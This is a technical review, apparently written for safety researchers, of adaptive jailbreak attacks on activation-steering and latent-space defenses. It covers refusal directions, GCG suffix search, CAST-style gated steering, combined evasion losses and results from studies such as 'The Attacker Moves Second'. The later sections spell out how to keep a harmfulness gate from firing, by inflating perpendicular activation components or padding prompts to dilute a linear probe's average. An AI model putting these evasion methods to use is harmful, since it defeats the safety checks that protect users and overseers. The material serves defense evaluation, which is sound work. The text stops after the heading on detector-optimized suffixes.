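# Adaptive attacks against activation steering and latent-space defenses

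## How steering defenses work and how jailbreaks are optimized

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. As a defense, steering usually pushes the model toward refusing. A developer finds the internal pattern associated with refusal and adds more of it. Steering is one of several latent-space defenses, which act on a model's internal state rather than its text. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, and a steering defense is of little use if it only stops attackers who don't know about it. To judge whether one holds up against adaptive attacks, a reader needs to know how steering changes the model's computation and how attackers search for prompts that get around it.

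### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer does two things. Its attention part gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time, then processes the result. Both parts add their output to the token's vector and overwrite nothing. For the token at position i:

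x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ at the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

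Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a defender adds at layer 15 persists through every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text that an attacker appends to a request can change activations only after the request, including at the positions from which the model begins its answer.

### The refusal direction

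Chat models learn to refuse during safety training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that this behavior hangs largely on one direction in activation space. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

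r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This difference of means gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and formatting token. The researchers tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that was best at causing refusal when added and preventing it when removed, with little other change to the model.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction, r, to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them answer harmful ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be dangerous.

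*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still applies the same subtraction, but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they are harmful. Later work has weakened the case for a single refusal direction. In the studies that *Minionese* (2026) reviews, one group found cones of directions that can mediate refusal, and another separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct. Steering along them still produced a shared trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, so a defender probably can't avoid that trade-off by picking a different category's vector.

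### What the edit does, and four ways to apply it

The basic steering edit is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector scaled to length 1 (for instance, the refusal direction), and α is the strength. The edit raises the component of h along v by α and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

The steering strength α is hard to tune because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the text incoherent. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a range of values on Mistral-7B under a prefix-injection attack, a template that pushes the model to open its answer with agreement. They added the vector to the attention output at eight layers, not to the accumulated residual stream. The attack succeeded 97% of the time without steering, 88% at α = 1, 39% at α = 1.5 and 15% at α = 2, but its success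 rate rose again to 78% at α = 3 and 87% at α = 4. At α = 4 only 40% of the outputs were coherent, and automated scoring can mistake incoherent text for compliance. But 89% were still coherent at α = 3, so incoherence can't explain the whole rebound. The effective strength also differs between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.5 was enough to cut attack success from 26% to 7%.

Always-on steering applies the edit to every input:

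h′ = h + αv, for all prompts

This is the simplest kind. It makes no decision about the prompt, so it offers an attacker no decision to manipulate.

Gated steering, also called conditional steering, first scores the prompt x with a detector s and adds the vector only if the score passes a threshold θ:

h′ = h + g(x)·αv, where g(x) = 1 if s(x) > θ and 0 otherwise

The best-known example is CAST (conditional activation steering), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). CAST's detector measures how well the activation aligns with a stored "condition vector". The detector runs once, on the prompt, and if it fires, CAST applies the refusal vector at every token of the answer. Bosco and Srinivasan also decide whether to steer once per prompt. They explain that the tokens following a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that checked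 every token would keep re-triggering itself.

Projection and clamping set the component along a direction to a chosen value, whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v, with v of length 1

Setting c = 0 erases the direction, which is called projection, while any other c holds the component at a constant value, which is called clamping. A variant clamps only when the component leaves an allowed range. Arditi and colleagues used projection to remove refusal, and showed that anyone with the weights can build the same change into the model permanently. A developer using these edits as a defense would instead erase or clamp a direction tied to harmful behavior. When Bosco and Srinivasan projected a harm-related subspace out of the residual stream of Falcon-Mamba-7B, prefix-injection success fell only from 98% to 95%.

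Input-dependent steering drops the on-off switch and lets the size or direction of the push vary smoothly with the activation. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), by Sheng, Shen and colleagues, the formula is

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is a fixed strength and Δ is a matrix fitted so that Δh comes out near zero for benign prompts and near the refusal vector for malicious ones.

Steering differs from detection and from defenses that train the model. A detector that only flags reads activations and outputs a score, and a separate step, such as a canned refusal message or human review, determines the response. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Bosco and Srinivasan's gate only tied with a rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change the model's weights. Circuit-breaker training pushes the model's activations on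 harmful content away from the ones that would have produced a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training perturbs activations in the worst direction it can find and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation.

### How GCG builds a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse. Many are handwritten: a role-play, a fictional frame, an instruction to begin with a cheerful yes. Others come out of an optimizer, and the standard optimizer is GCG, greedy coordinate gradient, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request intact and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, which usually reads as gibberish. The search goes like this:

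1. Pick a target response. GCG uses an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has started this way tends to carry on. The restatement matters, because a target of "Sure" alone would reward a suffix that swaps the request for a harmless one.
2. Define the loss as the negative log probability of that target, L = −log p(target | prompt and suffix). A lower loss means the model is more likely to open with the target.
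3. Compute a gradient on the tokens. The computer represents each suffix token as a list with a 1 at the chosen vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of L with respect to that list estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much swapping it in would lower the loss.
4. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each suffix position, and draw 512 single-token swaps at random from this pool.
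5. Run the model on all 512 candidates, measure the real loss of each and keep the best one. Then go back to step 3, for 500 rounds.

Step 5 re-ranks the candidates because the gradient in step 3 is only a linear estimate, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a whole token. Twenty positions with 256 options each give 5,120 possible swaps per round. The search tests a tenth of them, or 512, for a total of 256,000 candidate prompts over 500 rounds.

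GCG is a small change from an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position before searching for replacements, but it had much higher success rates. Zou and colleagues report that a single suffix optimized over 25 harmful behaviors at once on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 88% of them with GCG and 36% with AutoPrompt. On 100 behaviors not used in the search, the rates were 84% and 35%. Suffixes fitted to small open models also worked on commercial models of the time. With several suffixes to try per request, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of behaviors for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2.

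Those figures are from 2023, and the standard budget is no longer a demanding test of every model. In 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan ran GCG for 500 steps with half as many candidates per step. It succeeded on 41% of behaviors against Mistral-7B, 6.7% against Qwen2.5-7B and none against Llama-3.1-8B. Since this attack fails on Llama-3.1-8B even without a defense, its failure on a defended version is not evidence that the defense works.

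GCG needs white-box access to the model's weights and gradients. Adding a fixed vector keeps the computation differentiable, so an attacker who also knows v and α can run the same search on the steered model.

### Scoring attacks and defenses

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw the prohibited behavior from the model, but it is difficult to decide which attempts succeeded. Early work often counted an attack as successful if the output contained none of a list of stock phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!". This method counts a page of nonsense as a success, and it counts a full harmful answer as a refusal if the answer notes that the act is illegal.

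Most later studies use an automated judge, a second language model that reads the response and labels it safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues reported both kinds of score, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge. A judge is especially useful for steered models, which may drift into safe, evasive text that contains no stock refusal phrase. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives this reason for using one on harmful prompts.

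An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the outputs. The 41% that Bosco and Srinivasan reported for GCG on Mistral-7B came from Llama Guard 3, while ShieldGemma, a judge from a different model family, gave 16% for the same attack. Two people also labeled a sample of Falcon-Mamba outputs, and Llama Guard 3 matched their consensus on 94.8% of the 97 completions compared. Its errors were safe answers that it counted as successful attacks. Success rates from different judges therefore aren't comparable, but a drop under the same judge is still informative.

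A detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so developers often fix the false positive rate in advance, at 1% or 5%, and report the true positive rate at that setting.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the whole system refuses. It differs from the detector's false positive rate because a model may refuse harmless requests even without a detector. Llama-3.1-8B without steering refuses 10% of the benign prompts in Bosco and Srinivasan's test, which come from XSTest, a set of safe requests worded to sound alarming. Adding a detector with no false positives would not change that rate.

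### Why defenders added gates

The always-on refusal vector was impractical as a defense because it caused over-refusal. Lee and colleagues added one to each of seven chat models and tested them on 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The steered models refused between 46.0% and 98.6% of the instructions. With the gate, they refused between 1.8% and 6.8%. The table shows results for four of the seven models and for the two transformers that Bosco and Srinivasan tested on XSTest.

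| Model | Study | Harmless prompts refused, no steering | Always-on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 3 Chat | Lee and colleagues | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Lee and colleagues | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | Lee and colleagues | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil | Lee and colleagues | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bosco and Srinivasan | 10.0% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
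| Mistral-7B | Bosco and Srinivasan | 11.0% | 69.0% | 11.0% |

A gentler vector does less damage but can still reduce compliance with benign prompts. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard refusal vector on Qwen2.5-7B cut attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with benign prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's optimized method raised compliance to 61.3%, but attack success rose to 27.5%.

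Gating did not make steering less safe in Bosco and Srinivasan's test. Their detector fired on every harmful prompt, so gated and always-on steering stopped exactly the same attacks, and prefix-injection success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28% to 2% either way. Lee and colleagues' gate missed some harmful prompts. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98.0% of harmful prompts with always-on steering, 83.3% with gated steering, and 19.3% with no steering.

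The near-perfect over-refusal figures for Llama and Mistral are somewhat suspect because Bosco and Srinivasan trained their detector on the same sort of alarming-but-safe prompts they tested it on. They call this a weak test themselves. On OR-Bench-hard, a tougher set of harmless prompts from outside that distribution, their gate on Falcon-Mamba wrongly flagged 21% of requests, and the system as a whole refused 46.3%.

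A model that refuses 87% of alarming-sounding but harmless questions can't be shipped, and a gate is the obvious fix. But the gate also gives attackers a new target, the detector. If a prompt keeps the detector's score below θ, g(x) is zero, so the refusal vector isn't added and the prompt reaches the original, undefended model.

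## What makes an attack adaptive

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or optimizes it with knowledge of the defense it targets. An attacker who knows about a gate can search for prompts that don't trigger it. Without that knowledge, an attacker will find such prompts only by chance.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that anyone who proposes a defense should ask what attacks might defeat it, and then show that each of them fails.

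Evaluators often use one of three other kinds of attack in place of an adaptive one. The first is a static attack, in which the evaluator replays prompts that were written or optimized earlier, often for a benchmark, without tailoring them to the defense.

A transferred attack is optimized against the undefended model. For steering, the attacker runs GCG on the model without the vector, then pastes the resulting suffix into a prompt for the steered model. Carlini and colleagues recommend this as an extra check because it can expose a defense that only disrupts the attacker's gradients. But a failed transfer is weak evidence that a defense works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that even the best transferred attacks on image classifiers typically succeed less than half the time.

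A stronger attack has a better optimizer or more computing power. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new token-search algorithms while practicing on three unrelated models, which they tried to make output random strings of tokens. The best new algorithm then succeeded 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm. Both algorithms ran their searches on the defended model and had the same information about the defense, so the 18-point gap comes only from a difference in strength.

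Adaptive attacks needn't be sophisticated. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried on themselves.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker runs GCG through a steered model with the vector always on and ignores the gate. The resulting suffix is adaptive with respect to the steering vector but static with respect to the gate. If the suffix works, the defense has a problem, but if it fails, the evaluator learns only that the steering vector withstood this search, and the gate's robustness remains untested. Carlini and colleagues' checklist rules out this partial test because it calls for attacks on the full defense, end to end.

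A person who rewords a request after each refusal is making an adaptive attack, even if they don't know that a defense exists. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply and revises can learn from this feedback where the defense fails. The automated attacker in *AttriGuard* (2026) gets both a written description of the defense and a summary of which actions it blocked.

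*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much a defense's documentation helps an attacker, using MELON, a defense for AI agents. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. On Llama-3.3-70B, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time when given the paper and the code. With that information, the search produced instructions that switch themselves off during the dummy task.

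An attack that replays previously successful prompts is static, even if the prompts were clever. Tramèr and colleagues found that many papers called an attack adaptive when it had broken an earlier defense and was reused unchanged against the new one. Replaying prompts does reproduce a real break if they came from a search against the same defense, but they become a static test again once the defender retrains the detector or moves the threshold.

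### Two ways through a gated defense

A gate either fires or stays silent, so every successful attack on gated steering falls into one of two groups:

P(success) = P(gate silent and model complies) + P(gate fires and model complies despite the push)

Let q be the share of attack prompts on which the gate fires. Let a be the compliance rate among the prompts that slip past, and b the compliance rate among the prompts that get steered. Then

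P(success) = (1 − q)·a + q·b

For a made-up defense with q = 0.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the first term is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the second is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, for a total of 0.26, or 26%.

| Change | q | a | b | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 26% |
| Perfect push | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 8% |
| Perfect gate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Attacker silences the gate | 0 | 0.8 | any | 80% |
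| Same, at the cost of half the compliance | 0 | 0.4 | any | 40% |

Improving only one part of the defense can't take the attack's success rate below the floor set by the other. A perfect vector would still leave the 8% of prompts that the gate misses, and a perfect gate would still leave 20%. That 20% is slightly more than the original second term because the prompts the gate newly catches still have a one-in-five chance of overcoming the steering.

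The last two rows show why adaptive attacks matter. The rates q, a and b depend on the attack as much as on the defense, and an attacker who targets the gate is trying to change q. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, the gate fired on every harmful prompt, which makes q equal to 1 and the first term zero, but those prompts weren't designed to avoid the gate.

The same formula covers simpler defenses. Always-on steering has q = 1, so the formula reduces to b. A detector that blocks whatever it flags has b = 0, which leaves (1 − q)·a. But input-dependent steering has no silent state, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

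*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) estimates the first term for detectors by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that went undetected. The paper's own detector, MTK, tracks how a prompt's activations rank among those of known benign and malicious prompts, layer by layer. Under attack on Llama-2-7B, the model complied 72% of the time and MTK caught 76% of the prompts, so the paper reports 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%. But the product equals the joint probability only if compliance and evasion are independent. Given those two rates, the true share of prompts that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, and counting those prompts directly would give the exact figure.

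### The attack objective

An attacker who wants compliance and a silent gate has to optimize for both. The usual recipe adds two losses:

L(x) = L_behavior(x) + λ·L_evasion(x)

The behavior loss is typically the one used in GCG, and the evasion loss is often the detector's score. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, add the evasion loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the behavior loss. Zhang and colleagues weight the behavior loss by 1 − λ and the evasion loss by λ, which is equivalent after rescaling.

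The weight λ sets the trade-off between jailbreaking the model and evading the detector. At λ = 0 this is an ordinary jailbreak, and the detector may well catch it. If λ is very large, the search can settle on a prompt that looks benign but gets a refusal or a harmless answer. The attacker only needs to get the score under the threshold, so one fix is to use the loss max(0, s(x) − θ), which drops to zero once the score reaches θ.

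For gated steering, the objective differs for each term of the decomposition. To succeed without triggering the gate, the attacker computes the behavior loss on the unsteered model and adds the evasion loss. To succeed even when the gate fires, the attacker computes the behavior loss on the steered model and sets λ to zero. An attacker can run both searches and keep whichever prompt works.

The combined objective makes attacks much better at evading detectors that read activations. In Bailey and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, for the median type of ordinary attack, the better probes caught over 90% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Attacks optimized against the probes often cut detection from 100% to zero while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined objective on four published detectors that read internal signals. By their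 product measure, an average of 60% of attacks on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B both succeeded and escaped detection, and a λ of 0.1 or less was enough to achieve this.

MTK held up much better, but the details call for caution. Its ranks have no useful gradient, so the researchers had to write stand-in evasion losses. One pulled the prompt's activations toward a whole bank of benign examples. Raising λ, the weight on evasion, from 0.1 to 0.9 produced the expected trade-off, cutting detection from 80% to 29% but also compliance from 62% to 21%. Another loss pulled the activations toward only the nearest benign example. With that loss, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut compliance from 75% to zero but raised detection from 75% to 100%. Putting more weight on evasion shouldn't make a prompt easier to catch. The most likely explanation is that this loss was a poor proxy for what MTK measures, which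 would make the result weak evidence about the detector. Tramèr and colleagues list poor proxy losses as a common reason for adaptive tests to fail.

Tramèr and colleagues also advise against using several loss terms where one will do, because balancing them is hard. One image defense they studied flagged inputs whose class scores shifted suspiciously under random noise, with a claimed detection rate of 71%. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Attacks with this single objective fooled the classifier every time and cut detection to 17%. Averaging the objective over random noise cut detection to zero.

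### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned these habits from work on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes early attacks on defenses against them. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and got around the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples.

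Carlini and colleagues' checklist followed in 2019, and practice improved. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defenses tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, most of which had come with an adaptive test. One model's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. They needed no new tools, because the original evaluators had used known methods badly or hadn't thought hard enough about the specific defense. A paper that reports an "adaptive attack" therefore doesn't show much unless readers know what the attack was designed to do.

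### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions applied this approach to language models. They argued that evaluation had gone backward because defenders were replaying fixed lists of jailbreaks or running generic GCG with small budgets. Most of the twelve defenses they studied had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

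Some of the twelve target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The defenses fall into four groups:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds an optimized protective prompt.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model's weights using examples of attacks.
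- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor put a separate classifier around the model.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON run hidden checks that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

The attacks came from four families, all built on a loop of proposing prompts, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again. The gradient attack was GCG, used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training read the methods section of the defense's paper, proposed a prompt, saw the result and revised it over five rounds, with training updates between sessions. The search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was human red-teaming, through a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

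Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of attempts against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on 100% of attempts against Circuit Breakers and in every StruQ case tested. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a static benchmark for agents, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The table shows the other seven defenses on AgentDojo with two of the underlying models.

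| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

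In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the static attack fails even with no defense, so any added defense would get a perfect score on the static test, whether or not it works.

The table also shows that Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would close that gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The PIGuard filter also reduced the share of tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Human attackers did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with one automated run, and the best single contestant who tried all 29 got 75%.

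None of the twelve defenses steers activations. The closest is Circuit Breakers, whose training loss is computed on them. The attack that beat it didn't need access to activations, because its reward came from the likelihood of the target text and a classifier's score for the output. The filters resemble a gate, but three of the four are small classifiers that take text as input, and the fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a steering defense tested only against static attacks, but it doesn't show how such a defense would perform against adaptive ones.

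### Automated attackers, and the case for the defense

It is no longer safe to assume that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", as Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language model agents the code of published image defenses and asked them to break the defenses. The agents broke at most 21% of the real-world defenses in the paper's first version, and a combination of agents broke 37% in the final version. Those agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

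*Claudini* also includes a more tailored attack, which its agents developed by practicing directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe. Their best algorithm fooled the model on 80% of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. People still chose the objective, and the agents mostly recombined known techniques. The researchers want attacks of this kind to become the minimum test for any new defense.

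Some defenses survive adaptive testing. *AutoDojo* (2026) adaptively attacked five defenses that had kept a static attack's success rate near zero. Four failed and one, Progent, held. Progent's developers had attacked it themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Progent works mostly through fixed rules outside the model. Nasr and colleagues had left out a related type of defense, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. The twelve defenses they tested are therefore not a fair sample of what a defender could build. Steering can't be protected in this way, though, because the attacker's tokens affect the activations that the gate reads.

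Defenders also object that strong attacks are unrealistic. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* avoids GCG-style suffixes partly because they are unreadable and unlike anything a user would send, and tests against a conversational attacker instead. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard how much compute an attack needs, arguing that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. The objection that attacks need too much compute is somewhat reasonable for GCG, which uses hundreds of thousands of candidate prompts. It is much weaker for their search attack, which needed a median of 13 to 110 queries when it succeeded, depending on the model and defense.

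The contest results are more favorable to defenders if attackers can make only a few attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. An attacker with unlimited attempts will still succeed, but one who loses their account after a few failures may not.

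## How an attacker keeps the harmfulness gate from firing

A gate such as CAST's reduces each prompt to a single score. How hard it is to keep the gate from firing depends on how the defender calculates that score, which tokens it includes and what the threshold is.

### CAST's gate

Lee and colleagues build the gate from a condition vector, c. They had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts covering 45 categories of harm, and paired each one with a harmless instruction. At each layer, they averaged each prompt's activations over all of its tokens, centered the data, and took c to be the first principal component, the direction along which these averages vary most.

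When a prompt arrives, CAST takes the activation h at one chosen layer and finds its projection onto c, meaning the part of h that lies along c:

proj(h) = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

The gate scores how well h matches this projection, using cosine similarity, and a step function turns the score into a decision:

s(h) = cos(h, proj(h))

g = 1 if s(h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The score is simpler than it looks. Let p be the component of h along c, and let z be the length of everything perpendicular to c. The dot product of h with its projection is p², the projection has length |p|, and h has length √(p² + z²). Dividing gives

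s(h) = p² / (|p| · √(p² + z²)) = |p| / √(p² + z²) = |cos(h, c)|

The score uses an absolute value, so an activation pointing directly away from c scores as high as one pointing along it. The score is also a ratio, so increasing the perpendicular part lowers it even if the harmful component p stays the same.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a component of 3 along c and 4 perpendicular to it. Its length is 5 and its score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the attacker adds text that raises the perpendicular component to 5.5, the length becomes 6.26 and the score drops to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt triggers the gate and the second doesn't, although the harmful component is 3 in both. In general, the gate doesn't fire once the perpendicular component z exceeds |p|·√(1/θ² − 1), where p is the component along c and θ is the threshold. In this example, that limit is 5.2.

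A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to c, so an attacker can make z larger in many ways. But transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, so a larger z also shrinks the harmful component that the next layer receives. The attacker also can't set activations directly and has to find text that increases z without spoiling the request.

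In practice, Lee and colleagues use a slightly different score, cos(h, tanh(proj(h))), "for more predictable behavior". The tanh function squashes each number in the projection to between −1 and 1, so the squashed projection no longer points exactly along c and the score no longer equals |cos(h, c)|. An attacker can still lower the score by lengthening h in a direction perpendicular to both c and the squashed projection. This increases the length of h without changing p, the squashed projection or its dot product with h.

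A grid search sets the threshold. It tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 balances the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful against the share of harmful prompts flagged. The direction of comparison is part of the search because harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones at some layers. The gates for general harmfulness came out as follows:

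| Model | Layer checked | Score at which the gate fires |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr Beta | 2 | above 0.558 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 7 | above 0.139 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 15 | above 0.05 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 8 | above 0.031 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 8 | below 0.065 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 | below 0.048 |
| OLMo SFT | 8 | below 0.04 |

The worked example applies to the four models whose gates fire above a threshold, and its numbers are closest to Zephyr's. On NeuralDaredevil, Hermes and OLMo, extra perpendicular length would make the gate fire, so an attacker has to raise the score by increasing the component along c or shrinking the perpendicular component.

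The grid search uses only ordinary prompts, so it picks the threshold that best separates harmful from harmless ones and doesn't account for how far an attacker could move a score. Lee and colleagues didn't test the gate against an attack designed to evade it. Bosco and Srinivasan include a version of CAST among their baselines, but with their own detector, so they didn't test the cosine gate either.

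### Diluting an average

Bosco and Srinivasan attacked their own gate on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Instead of attention, the model uses a running state that it updates at each token. Their detector is a linear probe. It averages the activations of the prompt's tokens, computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that average plus a constant, and converts the score to a probability. The gate fires if the probability is above 0.5, which is the same as a raw score above zero.

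For a linear probe, the score of the average activation equals the average of the scores of the individual tokens. If a request has n tokens with an average score of A, and the attacker appends m tokens with an average score of B, the prompt's score is

(n·A + m·B) / (n + m)

An attacker can therefore offset the request's score by adding harmless padding. If a 20-token request averages +8 per token and the padding scores −4 per token, 40 tokens of padding bring the total to zero, and any more keep the gate from firing.

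Bosco and Srinivasan tried to keep the gate from firing by appending benign sentences to harmful prompts. With two sentences, the gate still fired and attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. With four, it fired on 81% of prompts and attack success was 19%. With six, it fired on 30% and success was 67%, and with eight, it fired on 6% and success was 90%. If steered prompts succeeded 2.5% of the time at every padding length, about 90% to 96% of unsteered prompts succeeded. So the padding kept the detector from flagging the request but did little to stop the model from answering it. The attack needs no access to the model beyond the ability to send it a prompt.

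The threshold caused much of the problem. Padding lowered the harmful prompts' typical score from 7.86 to −3.8, but benign prompts scored around −23.69. With a cutoff at zero, a prompt could score far above typical benign prompts and still pass. Bosco and Srinivasan lowered the threshold to about −18, the score that only 1% of benign prompts exceed. The gate then fired on every prompt they tested, with up to 256 appended sentences.

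The recalibrated gate still fired because padding can't pull the average score below the padding's own average, which was well above −18. The padding probably scored this high because it came after the request. The model carries information about the request forward, so the padding's activations probably contained traces of it.

The 256 sentences may be a less severe test than they sound, because the detector's listed settings average over at most 128 prompt tokens. If that limit applied here and kept the start of the prompt, only the first dozen or so sentences could affect the score. An easier attack would then be to put the request after 128 tokens of harmless text, where the detector would not process it.

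Recalibration also doesn't guarantee protection against better padding. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that text written to score as strongly harmless could in principle pull the average below the new threshold. Based on their typical scores, padding that scored like an ordinary benign prompt would need about four and a half times as many tokens as the request. The main difficulty would be finding padding that still scores this low after a harmful request.

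### A suffix optimized against the detector

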